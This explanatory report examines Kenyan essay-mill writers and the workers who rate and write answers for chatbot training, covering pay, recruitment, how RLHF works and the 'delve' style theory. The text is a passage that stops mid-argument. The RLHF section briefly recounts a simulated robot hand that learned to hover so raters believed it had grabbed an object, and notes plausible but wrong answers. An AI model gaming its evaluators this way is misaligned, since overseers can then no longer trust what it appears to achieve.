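# Contract-cheating writers and the workforce that produces AI feedback data

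## What are contract cheating and AI feedback work, and who does them?

In contract cheating, a student pays or asks someone else to do assessed work and hands it in as their own. Much of it now runs through essay mills, businesses that sell such work online and pass the orders to hired writers. Many of those writers live in Kenya, where the trade is euphemistically called "academic writing".

AI feedback work is newer than contract cheating. Companies that develop chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' answers, rate them, correct them or write better ones. The companies use the results, known as human feedback data, to train and test the models. The people who do this work (feedback workers, whatever their job title) live all over the world, and some live in Kenya too.

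Contract cheating and AI feedback work both suit educated people who are fluent in English and can write decent prose on an unfamiliar subject by a deadline. This similarity raises the question of how many people have done both, and whether habits from one job affected the quality or honesty of their work in the other. Both are hard to study because clients expect secrecy, though researchers have had longer to study the essay writers.

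### How an essay order reaches Kenya

A student orders work on a website by choosing a subject, a page count, the grade they want and a deadline, then entering a card number. The deadline can be six hours or six months away. KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'*, a podcast interview with the makers of a documentary about the trade, put the price at about $8 a page for ordinary work and more for engineering or medicine. Eloise King, who directed the documentary, said that writers get about 30% of the fee and the agency takes the rest.

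The mill then offers the job to its account holders, who in Kenya are often not the people who write the essays. Accounts are hard to get because some mills ask for degree certificates and set English tests, and some charge for access. *The White-Collar Hustle* (Walker, 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis based on interviews with 27 current and former writers and a wider online survey, describes students who could not open an account because they had not yet graduated or could not afford one. One of them quoted a price of 70,000 shillings, or about £700. People without accounts therefore write for account owners, who collect the orders.

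Account holders also buy and sell accounts, because a profile with years of five-star reviews brings in work that a new one can't. The BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* describes a former teacher, Kennedy, who had bought more than ten accounts, some for as much as 500,000 shillings (about $4,550 at the time). The profile pictures on the mills' sites mostly showed white faces. A student who thought they were hiring a well-reviewed academic in the West might get someone like David, a 23-year-old Kenyan undergraduate whom the BBC also interviewed. David worked under someone else's account for 250 shillings (about $2.28) a page and could write 15 pages a day.

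These figures give a rough idea of how a student's payment is divided. A five-page essay at $8 a page costs the student $40. If the mill takes half, the most the BBC reported, the account holder gets $20. A hired writer at David's rate gets about $11.40 of that, a little under 30% of what the student paid, and the account holder keeps the remaining $8.60. King's 30% and the BBC's half may well both be right, if King's figure describes the hired writer's share and the BBC's describes the mill's. The split varies a good deal. One of Walker's interviewees passed on $2 of every $10 order, while another claimed to give his writers 70 to 90%.

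### Account holders and the people under them

*The 3 a.m. Phone Call* (Melia, Wahu and colleagues, 2023), a draft study backed by the German research institute GIGA, gives the most detailed account of how this hiring works. The researchers surveyed Kenyan online workers by phone in 2018 and again in 2023. The second survey reached 570 people, of whom 287 were current or former online writers, a category that includes people who write blog posts and product reviews as well as essays for students. The study describes the writers' teams as unregistered but otherwise like small firms. An account manager brings in orders, assigns them to writers, and deals with the platform. Respondents guessed, on average, that 68% of Kenyan online writers work under somebody else.

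The mills appear to know this. Some platforms make account holders bid for each job, while others let them take jobs off a list. Certain accounts let the holder take several jobs at once. In a writers' social media group, Melia and colleagues found an account for sale that allowed 65. Most orders are due within a day or two, so no one person could complete that many.

In Walker's survey, 77% of current writers had entered the trade through a friend or relative, who would typically train them for a few weeks and then employ them. The new writer might later buy an account and do the same for someone else. The account holder usually sets a deadline some hours before the client's, to leave time for editing, and pays the writer only if the client accepts the essay. If the client, a student abroad, rejects it, both can go unpaid.

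Some of these teams shared a roof. Joan, one of Walker's interviewees, spent a long university holiday in a three-bedroom apartment with five other students, whose employer gave them food and lodging and paid them less per essay in return. Teresios Bundi, an essay writer whose career The New York Times has described, earned $7 for his first essay and later $40 to $70 a paper, and sublet orders to hired students in a house of desks and mattresses. (A Teresios Bundi also appears among the research associates whom Melia and colleagues thank. If he is the same man, the press and the academics were drawing partly on one informant, which is worth remembering where their accounts agree.)

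Writers in Kenya often work at night because their customers are in other time zones. Patricia Kingori, the Oxford sociologist at the centre of the documentary, told KQED that a British student with a deadline the next day tends to give up at around ten in the evening and start looking for help, so writers in Kenya set their alarms for one or two in the morning. Orders from American students come even later. Melia and colleagues heard in interviews that more than half of demand came from the United States, and that most new orders and requests for revision arrived between midnight and six in the morning, Kenyan time. When they asked writers whether they had to work late at night on tight deadlines, 92% said yes. Moses, a biology student whom Walker interviewed, wrote from eleven at night until half past four, slept for three hours and went to class. Several of the students Walker interviewed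 said their own grades had dropped.

A writer's earnings depended mostly on their place in the chain. The largest groups in Walker's survey made between 1,000 and 5,000 shillings a week, roughly $10 to $50, often while studying for a degree. In the 2023 phone survey, 80% of respondents reported 20,000 to 50,000 shillings a month ($150 to $380). Kennedy, with his accounts and his team, told the BBC he made around 150,000. For comparison, HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, surveyed 314 Kenyan online gig workers of all kinds, and most earned between 10,000 and 30,000 shillings a month. All these figures are self-reported by people the researchers could reach, and Melia and colleagues suspect that the better-paid ones understate their income to avoid the tax authority's attention. Still, it is fairly clear that essay writing paid better than many of the alternatives but didn't make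 most writers well off, at least before chatbots reduced demand after 2022.

### Why Kenya

Kenya's universities teach in English and produce far more graduates than the job market can absorb. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* dates the essay-writing boom to about a decade before the report, when young graduates could not find jobs that matched their skills or paid their bills. In both phone surveys by Melia and colleagues, more than 80% of working respondents had attended university or were still enrolled. Essay writers started especially young, most of them in their third or fourth year of study, and their median age in 2018 was 23.

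Internet access made it possible to do the work from home. Walker dates widespread broadband to around 2006. Most of the writers who answered the survey worked from home, and far fewer worked from internet cafés.

The state also contributed, though not in the way it intended. Kenyan governments saw digital work as a remedy for youth unemployment and planned for large outsourcing companies in purpose-built parks, but by 2010 the outsourcing sector had only about 500 seats. In 2016 the government launched Ajira Digital, a programme to get a million young people into online jobs, under the slogan "online work is work". Walker argues that essay writers ended up fulfilling the policy in their own way, working from home and outside the tax system. That seems a fair reading of the outcome, but the state did not promote essay writing itself. Melia and colleagues note that the government-sponsored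 training courses for online workers actively discouraged it.

The law has done little to stop the trade. Offering these services is illegal in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and some American states, according to KQED. The writers work far from the places with these bans, and Kenya had no law against ghostwriting when Citizen Digital published *University students in Europe, US paying Kenyans to do their academic work* in 2019.

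### How many essay writers there were

The most common estimate is 40,000 writers, which KQED gave for Nairobi alone. It seems to go back to Kingori's 2021 journal article, *Kenya's “Fake Essay” Writers and the Light they Shine*, which mentions "conservative estimates of over 40,000 known writers" and cites three works in support. One is the Citizen Digital story, in which two writers talk about their pay. It gives a value for the world market but no count of writers. The other two are a 2016 article by Jeffry White on dissertation services and a 2019 conference paper on online work in Kenya by Elvis Melia, Otto Kässi, Patrick Karanja and Bundi.

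That conference paper is the most likely source, because its lead authors, Melia and Kässi, produced an estimate of about the right size. They combined their 2018 phone survey with data from online platforms and calculated that 36,452 Kenyans were earning money online, with a 95% confidence interval of 25,000 to 53,700. But their figure covers the whole country and every sort of online work, including transcription and web design. A 2019 report by the aid organisation Mercy Corps, which HIIG cites, gives 36,500 for the same broad group. If this is where the 40,000 came from, a national total for all online workers was at some point misreported as a city total for essay writers.

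The same survey allows a slightly better estimate. Of the people who answered in 2018, 40% wrote essays for students, and 40% of 36,452 is about 14,600. The researchers also asked 73 online workers to guess how big each line of work was. Their guesses for writing averaged 66.5%, which would give about 24,000, but many of them did not separate student essays from web articles, so that number is probably too high for essays alone. Walker's thesis repeats an older estimate between the two, 20,000.

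The survey's 40% could be too high or too low because the sample was not random. Some contacts came from the government courses that discouraged essay writing, and others from WhatsApp groups devoted to it. HIIG also points out that online workers in Kenya are hard to count because several people may share one account. The size of the workforce also varies with the academic calendar, and Kingori thinks it may double at the end of a semester. "Tens of thousands" is a reasonable description of the trade at its peak, but no one has shown a count that supports the precise figure of 40,000 in Nairobi.

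A figure for all writing and translation was similarly taken as a figure for essay writing. The Online Labour Index, which Kässi and Vili Lehdonvirta set up at Oxford, tracks jobs on the largest general freelancing platforms, such as Upwork. It put about 70% of Kenyan online freelancers in the category "writing and translation". In a clip from the documentary that KQED played, Kingori and Lehdonvirta give the figure as 72%, and Lehdonvirta adds that "we know it's just writing essays" for students in rich countries. The index can't show that, because the category also includes translation, blog posts and product descriptions. In the 2018 survey, 40% of respondents wrote essays and 26% wrote web articles. By those figures, about three in five Kenyan online writers were essay writers.

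In a 2020 discussion paper for the German Development Institute, Melia explained that the index cannot measure group work or deals made off the platforms, and essay writers do a lot of both. So there may have been more essay writing than the index recorded, even though the 72% overstates the share of recorded work that was essays.

### What feedback workers do

Feedback work takes a few basic forms, and one worker may do several of them in a day. One is writing model answers. The worker gets or makes up a question a user might ask, then writes the reply the developer would like the chatbot to give, such as an explanation, working code, or a polite refusal to help with a crime.

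In comparison work, the chatbot writes the replies and the worker chooses between them. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2023) followed a worker in Texas, identified as Anna, whose job was to talk all day with Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. Each time she typed something, Sparrow gave two replies and she picked the better one. She had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, check that the chatbot wasn't giving medical advice or pretending to be human, and explain her choice in writing. Often both replies were bad and she still had to choose, but she could also write a better one herself, which she did in about half of those cases.

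Workers also write marking criteria. For a question about how a tenant can get a deposit back, a worker might list what a good answer must contain, such as the legal time limit and what to do if the landlord refuses, and how many points each item is worth. Another person or an AI model can then mark any number of answers against the list. Reviewers check other workers' submissions and correct them or send them back. Some of Anna's colleagues moved up into that role.

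This work has continued as models have improved. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to review real conversations with ChatGPT. The contractors read what the user typed, summarised what the user seemed to want, and then rated and critiqued a set of possible replies. Their tasks included making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

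### How a choice between two answers changes a chatbot

When a worker picks the better of two answers, the choice affects the finished chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer.

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text. They then train it to imitate example answers that workers have written. Next, the model produces several answers to the same question, and workers choose the one they like best. Developers use a great many of these choices to build a second model, the reward model, which scores answers in place of a person.

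The reward model is trained on pairs of answers, each with a record of which one the worker picked. Training adjusts the model until it usually gives the picked answer the higher score, so nobody has to define what makes an answer good. The chatbot can then be trained for a while without new human judgments. It writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and over many rounds training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

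A worker's judgement can influence answers that the worker never saw, because the reward model applies the pattern it has learned to new cases. That pattern reflects what people approve of, which is not quite the same as what is true or useful. Dzieza gives an example from an early joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, in which researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grab an object. The hand ended up hovering between the object and the viewer, so that it only looked as if it had grabbed it, and the raters gave it credit. The equivalent in text is an answer that sounds expert but is wrong. People also disagree about text far more than about whether a hand is holding a ball. When OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train a model to write summaries, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on whether a summary was good.

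### From AI developer to worker

AI developers mostly buy feedback from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage the workers and sell what they produce. Two examples are Mercor and Scale AI, which owns the worker platforms Remotasks and Outlier. A developer tells the vendor what it needs, and the vendor turns the request into a project with instructions, a qualifying test and a code name. Workers log in to a platform, pass the test and pick up tasks. Their answers go to reviewers and then to the developer.

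Some information is lost at each step. When Dzieza did his reporting, the websites of Scale and Remotasks did not mention each other, and most of the annotators he interviewed did not know that the two were connected. Some had worked out which chatbot they were training by asking it. Developers want this secrecy because the tasks reveal what they are building. It also leaves outsiders without a good count of the workers. Dzieza found no detailed estimates for the wider trade, although the head of one vendor, Surge AI, said that it had 100,000 people on its books.

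An essay writer would find much of this familiar. Victor, who joined Remotasks as a university student in Nairobi, told Dzieza that projects tended to appear very late at night, so he woke about every three hours to check his queue. He swapped tips about good tasks in WhatsApp groups and held impromptu video calls to teach others. He was paid by the piece, and the client was an unnamed company abroad.

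### Image labelling and content moderation

Much of what journalists have written about AI work in Kenya concerns jobs other than giving feedback. Data labelling is the wider trade of tagging images, text, audio or video for AI, and human feedback is one part of it. Dzieza's article opens with Joe, a Nairobi graduate who marked every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in footage for self-driving cars. A clip of a few seconds took eight hours and paid about $10. Joe later ran training camps in the city, where 50 recruits arrived every two weeks to learn to sort clothes in selfies or draw boxes around motorcycles.

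Content moderation, which means removing violent images or hate speech from social media, is also a separate kind of work. The best-known story about Kenya and ChatGPT concerns work similar to moderation. Time magazine reported that the vendor Sama had paid workers less than $2 an hour to help train ChatGPT to recognise toxic material. Those workers sorted text into categories, which is a different task from judging which of two answers is better or writing an improved one.

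This matters quite a lot for the question of overlap, because years of writing essays are good practice for composing a model answer or criticising a chatbot's prose but don't help much with drawing boxes around motorcycles. Thousands of people in Nairobi learned to label images, but we can infer very little from that about how many Kenyans, former essay writers or not, have ever rated a chatbot's answers. Some certainly have. Victor had probably been helping to train ChatGPT, since one of his tasks came with instructions nearly identical to those OpenAI used. When Dzieza spoke to another Kenyan annotator in 2023, the man was rating a chatbot's responses on seven criteria.

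## Did essay writers move into AI feedback work?

Some Kenyan essay writers went on to do data work for AI companies, but few cases are documented and nobody has measured how common the move was. The motive is much clearer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students could get essays for free, and many of the writers they had paid needed other income.

### The fall in essay orders

Writers noticed a drop in demand and pay within months of ChatGPT's launch. Collins, a 27-year-old in the central Kenyan town of Nanyuki, made $900 to $1,200 a month from essays in 2022, but $500 to $800 when the news site Rest of World spoke to him the following year, according to an extract on downes.ca. *How is AI affecting freelance jobs?* (Zhu, 2024) also dates the drop to within a few months of the launch.

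Part of the trade seems to have recovered afterwards. Langat, a maths graduate who wrote nursing essays, told Context in May 2023 that his income had fallen sharply at the start of the year. He said the market had since picked up because some lecturers had learned to recognise AI-written work. Harold, a student in Wisconsin, went back to paying writers in Africa after his professor returned an essay he had written with ChatGPT.

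The recovery didn't last. Benjamin Ngugi, who had been writing in Nairobi for more than six years, said in People Daily's *Kenya’s academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs* (apparently from 2025) that work had been very hard to find since the previous year, except for writers with long-standing clients. The article also cites a Harvard report that found demand had fallen by 21% for digital freelancers generally and 30% for writing. Those percentages are at best a rough guide to what happened in Kenya, because they cover all kinds of freelance writing and student essays mostly go through the mills' own sites.

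In September 2026, Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur of The New York Times reported from Nairobi that the industry had shrunk to almost nothing. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, which summarises their article, adds a likely reason: an MIT committee found in August that AI could answer almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate courses. But one writer in the Times report, who gave only her first name, said business was as good as ever.

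Sociologist Patricia Kingori and director Eloise King, the team behind the documentary on the trade, also describe writers who adapted. King followed a Facebook group for essay writers worldwide, which grew from about 60,000 members in 2020 to roughly three times that in 2023. She told KQED that members first thought they were finished, then began to argue that a person who knew the subject could still do better than a chatbot.

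These accounts conflict less than they seem, because they describe different years and different writers. King's figures stop in about 2023, when Langat also thought the market was recovering. People tend to stay in a Facebook group after they have stopped working, so its size is a poor measure of orders. The one contented writer in 2026 may be among the few who kept their clients. There is therefore good evidence that orders fell sharply, though no mill has published the numbers that would show by how much.

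### The turn to humanizing

Much of the work that remains is humanizing, or editing AI-written text so that it passes as a person's work. Either the student or the writer may generate the draft. Kevin, another long-time writer interviewed by People Daily, generates drafts with AI and sells what he calls premium editing, but he finds the income unreliable because "everyone is trying to do the same". The contented writer in The New York Times also drafts with AI, then rewrites by hand instead of using the software sold for disguising machine text.

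Kingori told KQED that writers charge extra for this service because it takes more expertise. They have to find the false statements, check every reference and remove signs of chatbot use. Universities disagree about how much AI use to allow, and the writers use that confusion as a selling point.

Humanizing is quite close to feedback work, since both involve reading a chatbot's answer, finding what is wrong with it and writing a better version. Although students want text that nobody will recognise as AI-written and developers want to know where the model went wrong, an essay writer who had spent a year humanizing would have had useful practice for correcting model answers.

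Kenyan transcribers had already been through something similar. Frida Mwangi began transcribing recordings in 2015. The work began to decline in 2017, and employers told her to run the audio through software and correct the result. She found this slower than transcribing the audio herself, because the software garbled medical terms. She told The New York Times that the job eventually "went completely".

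Humanizing also gave essay writers a reason to stay in the trade. People Daily lists search-engine copy, content creation and virtual assistance among the other work they tried, but not AI data work. Bundi, the essay writer with the house full of desks, now works for a German government development organisation. The article may have left something out, but if thousands of essay writers had openly moved into training chatbots, an article about where they went would be likely to mention it.

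### People who did both jobs

The best evidence of a move comes from Alex Munyua, an essay writer who has described, under his own name, a brief period of data labelling and content moderation. That work has since disappeared too. His account shows that at least one person moved from essay writing into AI work, but data labelling and moderation often don't involve comparing or correcting a chatbot's answers, so it doesn't show that he ever did either.

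Other Kenyan AI workers have told their life stories in some detail, and most of those stories begin with something other than essay writing. Ephantus Kanyugi, now vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, graduated in economics in 2016 and could not find a job in finance. Arets recounts in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that he then sold clothes on the street and looked after animals, until a friend mentioned vacancies at CloudFactory, an outsourcing company that labels data. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, was a bored school administrator when she applied to the outsourcing firm Sama in 2017. Neither account mentions writing essays.

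Kanyugi is the sort of person who might have written essays for students. He was educated and unemployed, and he had a friend at CloudFactory who knew about online work. Many others like him had a friend with an essay account, so some people probably tried both kinds of work. But former essay writers have a reason not to mention that work to journalists, so its absence from a few published interviews is weak evidence either way.

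Dzieza's investigation has the same limitation. He spoke to more than two dozen annotators around the world, several of them in Kenya, and his article doesn't mention any essay writers among them. But he was writing about working conditions and secrecy, and had no particular reason to ask about essay writing.

### What surveys of the two workforces recorded

Surveys should give better evidence than anecdotes, but those of essay writers were done too early to show whether the writers moved into AI feedback work, and those of AI workers have concentrated on other subjects.

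Walker asked essay writers about their other work in the years before 2019. Of the 27 interviewees, 15 had done other digital work. Nine had written web content, four had translated or transcribed, and two had done data entry. Patrick, a peace studies graduate, combined essay writing with data entry and audio transcription. In the wider survey, about 30% of former writers had another job, such as farming, teaching, software engineering or radio presenting. Walker does not list labelling data for AI among these jobs. These writers seem to have taken up new kinds of online work readily, so many of them would probably have tried feedback work if offered it.

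The 2018 phone survey by Melia and colleagues had no category for AI labelling either. Essays, web articles and transcription accounted for 84% of respondents. Labelling could have been counted under data entry (4%) or miscellaneous work (3%). Even if everyone in both groups labelled data, they would have made up 7% of online workers, or about 2,500 people on the researchers' national estimate. The survey might have missed office staff at companies like Sama, because the researchers found respondents through online-work courses and WhatsApp groups. The survey also found that essay writers often went on to write web articles and less often took up transcription.

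In February 2023 the researchers called many of the same people again. They reached 55 former account holders and other ex-writers. Some had moved to different online work, and the researchers asked them to compare the new job with the old one. These calls are the closest thing to a record of where essay writers went. In their April 2023 draft, the researchers said they had yet to analyse the results on career paths and the use of ChatGPT. Even a full analysis would miss most of what happened, because the calls took place only three months after ChatGPT came out.

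The most recent survey on the AI side is *Life After Meta* (2026), which the wage-research foundation WageIndicator carried out with the Data Labelers Association. Most of the 57 respondents had a bachelor's degree, and their average age was about 27. A typical respondent would therefore have been at university around 2020, when the essay trade was near its peak, and could have written essays. But the published results cover pay, hours and stress, and don't include respondents' previous work.

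The WageIndicator survey gives two indirect reasons to doubt that most labellers came from essay writing. One is that men and women responded in similar numbers, whereas only 13% of the active essay writers in the 2018 survey were women. This difference may partly reflect who answered, since Melia and colleagues suspect that the true share of women was higher, and about 30% of the people who responded to an advert of Walker's were women. The other reason is pay. Men in the WageIndicator survey had earned about 26,100 shillings from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and women about 21,800, whereas the online writers Melia and colleagues reached in early 2023 reported around 37,000 to 41,000 a month. The figures come from different years and small samples, but they suggest that a writer who still had orders would have lost money by switching.

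Asking people about their past may not settle much. A labeller from Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, says in BehanBox's *data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026) that recruiters wanted applicants to present themselves as school-leavers, whatever degrees or training they had. Anyone who mentioned more risked rejection as "overqualified". The labeller complied and got the job. If this was common, even the vendors' own files may be wrong about their workers' backgrounds.

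### CVs and shared recruiting grounds

Public CVs and freelancer profiles are weaker evidence. Some list both "academic writing" and work for Remotasks or Outlier, which suggests that one person did both jobs, but they usually don't show which tasks the person did for the platform. "Academic writing" can also mean legitimate work, such as editing a thesis or helping a professor with a journal article.

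Essay writers can advertise their work under the more respectable name "academic writing", although King told KQED that they can't put it on a CV. When Walker checked Upwork in March 2019, 2,671 of its 20,694 Kenyan freelancers, or about 13%, listed academic writing as a speciality. On Freelancer.com, 2,790 of 12,194 did, or 23%. The profiles don't show how many of them wrote essays for students to hand in.

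The two trades also recruited in the same places. People heard about both kinds of work on campus, from friends and in WhatsApp groups.

AI recruitment was also very large. Kanyugi, who trained recruits for several platforms, told Arends and Cleary in *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), an Africa Uncensored investigation, that Kenya had over 100 trainers, each of whom had to bring 100 people a week into a boot camp. That would be 10,000 people a week. This can't have gone on for long with new people each time, since Kenyan universities produce only a little over 100,000 graduates a year. But even a few weeks at that rate would have put more people through a boot camp than the 2018 estimate of about 14,600 people writing essays for students.

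Given these numbers, some overlap would have happened by chance. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that nearly everyone he spoke to on a visit to Kenya had worked as a data labeller or content moderator, or knew someone who had. When his Uber driver heard that he was going to interview a labeller, she told him she did that work too.

However, attending a boot camp did not necessarily lead to a career in AI work. Kanyugi said that most recruits got no pay for their first month and that perhaps ten in a hundred stayed. An essay writer with regular orders would have had little reason to stay.

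### Why the overlap may be small

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that essay writers lost their jobs to ChatGPT and then went to work training its successors. According to Dzieza, Joe, the Nairobi trainer, began hearing at the end of 2022 that his former students' task queues were empty, and then got an email saying the Kenyan boot camps were closing. Colleagues told him the work was going to Nepal, India and the Philippines. So one of the main routes into AI work was closing in Kenya just as the essay trade began to shrink. In March 2024, Remotasks cut off many of its remaining Kenyan workers, according to labellers cited by AFP (2025).

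Pay rates also suggest an earlier date. Workers told Dzieza that Remotasks paid about $5 to $10 an hour when it first came to Kenya. Bundi had earned $7 for his first essay, which took three hours. At those rates, a hired essay writer had good reason to switch before ChatGPT existed. By early 2023, the Kenyan taskers Dzieza interviewed were making $1 to $3 an hour. Kanyugi remembers a similar decline, from at least $10 an hour in 2020 to $2 for three hours' work. If many essay writers did move, they most likely did so between about 2019 and 2022, when AI work paid well and the essay trade was still healthy.

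But most of the Kenyan AI work that people have described from those years was image labelling or content moderation, not feedback on chatbots. More recent accounts also tend to describe work of this kind. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now the association's secretary general, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic videos and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots, switching between invented characters. An essay writer might have found the second job familiar because it involved writing under a false identity, but Asia was writing the messages himself, not judging a model's answers.

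Moderation hasn't been a secure alternative either. Lilian, a former moderator in Nairobi interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), spent months at a time "on the bench" without a stable income. When Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, more than 1,000 workers in Kenya lost their jobs, according to WageIndicator.

The one early feedback workforce whose nationalities are partly known doesn't appear to have been Kenyan. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans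 at 17%. The only African nationality listed was Zimbabwean, at 5%, or one person. The survey covers a single team from several years ago, and fewer than half of the contractors replied, so there could have been Kenyans among the rest. But it is the most direct evidence available about who shaped an early model of this kind, and it doesn't support the idea that Kenyan essay writers did.

### The shift towards experts

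Demand for feedback has since moved towards people with credentials. Dzieza found that in 2023 a basic choice between two answers sold for about $1, while an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. Scale was advertising for people who knew law, chemistry, nutrition or poetry, and the best-paid work was in the United States. One reason was quality. The vendor Surge AI had rechecked a set of Reddit posts that workers in India had labelled by emotion for Google. Its staff, who knew American internet culture, judged 30% of the labels wrong, including one that marked "Hell yeah my brother" as annoyance.

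Some vendors also select for writing ability. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) surveyed 301 writers on Toloka, a platform that sells text for training chatbots, all of whom had been screened for professional experience and education. Essay writers have relevant skills but would struggle to document them. A person who has written hundreds of nursing essays may know a good deal about nursing but has no nursing qualification and can't easily submit the essays as samples. Someone like Langat, who has a mathematics degree, might still qualify on the strength of the degree.

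Antonio Casilli, a professor in Paris who has studied data work for over ten years, doubts that there has been much of a shift. He told Arends and Cleary that companies have always hired highly educated people, and that in his research he has found workers with doctorates training basic image-recognition systems. Kinyua made a similar point from experience, saying that an annotator with a doctorate earns the same as any other.

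The job adverts give some support to Casilli. Arends and Cleary collected more than 5,770 adverts for AI tutors that Mindrift, a platform belonging to Toloka, posted between March and July 2025, and found only 238 different job titles. Workers who had joined described waiting weeks or months for a task. Casilli and other researchers think the adverts partly serve to impress investors and clients with the size of the workforce. Mindrift says it needs a large pool of vetted people to meet clients' requests. On either account, the number of adverts for experts exaggerates the number of experts at work. Still, the higher prices for expert feedback are good evidence that developers want it, and that they value a general ability to write clear English on any subject less than they did.

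### Similar moves in other countries and trades

Journalists provide the best-documented parallel. Nieman Lab interviewed several who had taken projects on Outlier because staff jobs were disappearing and freelance assignments were becoming scarce. Some had more than a decade of experience, and none had heard of this kind of work until the year before. So people who lose writing work sometimes end up training chatbots, but journalists can list their previous work on an application, which essay writers may not be able to do.

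There is less evidence from other countries with essay-writing industries. Melia and colleagues cite research that ranks Kenya, Pakistan and India as the leading countries for this trade, and Langat named Nigeria, South Africa and parts of Southeast Asia as other important markets. Several of these places also supply AI workers. Some of InstructGPT's contractors came from the Philippines. South Africa had the third-largest number of Mindrift's adverts, and Blessing, a Nigerian worker, told Arends and Cleary about working on the platform for six months in 2024.

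Studies of those workers describe other routes into the job. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), based partly on interviews with 25 annotators in India, found that they were often engineering graduates who hoped the job would lead to work on advanced AI. Much like the Kenyan essay writers, they didn't have the careers they had trained for, but the study doesn't identify contract cheating as their route into annotation. The same countries appear in both trades because employers in both want educated English speakers who will work for low pay, so the overlap would exist even if no individual had ever done both jobs.

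### Three shares that are easily confused

When people ask how far the two workforces overlap, they may mean any of three things:

- the share of essay writers who moved into feedback work
- the share of feedback workers who used to write essays
- the share of one model's feedback that former essay writers produced.

The share of essay writers who moved into feedback work can be very different from the share of feedback workers who used to write essays. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 40,000 essay writers and 10% of them, or 4,000 people, moved. Suppose also that there are 200,000 feedback workers worldwide, roughly the sum of the 100,000 that Surge AI's head claimed in 2023 and the 100,000 or more on Outlier. Former essay writers would then make up 2% of the feedback workforce. With the better-supported figure of 14,600 essay writers, 10% is 1,460 people, or about 0.7% of that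 workforce.

A vendor might staff one project with 300 people in Nairobi, recruited by word of mouth among graduates. If 180 of them used to write essays, those 180 make up 60% of the project, even though they are less than 0.1% of all feedback workers. If each of them also completes twice as many comparisons as each of the other 120, they produce 75% of the project's data. If the project supplies 5% of the feedback used to train a particular model, they produce 3.75% of that model's feedback.

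The effect is stronger in a team as small as InstructGPT's, which had 40 contractors. Ten former essay writers would have been a quarter of the people shaping the model, but far too few to show up in any estimate of the wider workforce.

Former essay writers could therefore be a small share of the whole workforce and still have a large influence on one model. Finding many of them on one project would also be weak evidence about the industry. No known survey measures any of the three shares. The third is the hardest for outsiders to estimate, because they would need to know what the workers did before, which workers produced which judgements, and how much weight the developer gave to each batch.

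## Can the workforce be recognised in the way AI models write?

Outsiders can't see who produced a model's feedback, but some think they can recognise the workers in the model's writing. The best-known claim is about the word "delve", which chatbots have used far more often than people do. One theory is that African workers wrote or rated the answers that the chatbots learned from. The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and the theory is about where the workers come from, not whether they ever wrote essays for students.

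### Where the "delve" theory comes from

On 7 April 2024 Paul Graham, an American investor and essayist, posted that someone had sent him a cold email containing the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post got more than 17 million views. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed.

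Nine days later the journalist Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that workers in Nigeria had supplied training examples in their own English, producing a system that "writes slightly like an African". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes the main passage. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called Hern's explanation "a pretty solid theory". In his summary, Willison emphasised ratings, saying that Nigerian workers voted for the answers that sounded best to them. Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah, wondered whether Nigerian manners also explained ChatGPT's overly polite emails.

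The Kenyan version comes from the writer Marcus Olang, in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*. A client had asked him to redo a proposal with "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang accepts the resemblance and traces it to the exam that Kenyan children took at the end of primary school. Pupils had forty minutes to write an English composition, and a place at a good secondary school could depend on the mark. Teachers drilled them in lists of "wow words", so characters strode purposefully instead of walking. A good composition opened with a proverb and returned to it at the end. Olang sees this as the English of colonial administrators and missionaries, which Kenyan schools preserved after independence.

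In the essay, Olang gives a different cause from Hern's. He thinks that chatbots sound formal because they learned from books, academic papers and legal documents, and that Kenyan schools taught a similar kind of prose. If he is right, ChatGPT would sound Kenyan even if no Kenyan had ever rated an answer.

For "delve" to be evidence of African workers, four things have to be true:

- the word is commoner in those workers' English than in other people's
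- the workers prefer answers that contain it, or put it in the answers they write
- the preference survives training and appears in the finished model
- no other cause explains the overuse as well.

### Is "delve" commoner in African English?

Researchers have searched several large collections of text, none of which consists of the business English that Hern described. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that became much more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. "Delves" rose the most, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. They then looked up the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has roughly a million words for most of the national varieties it covers, and found no variety in which they were especially common. But such a word may occur only once or twice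 in a million words, so the check could have missed a real difference.

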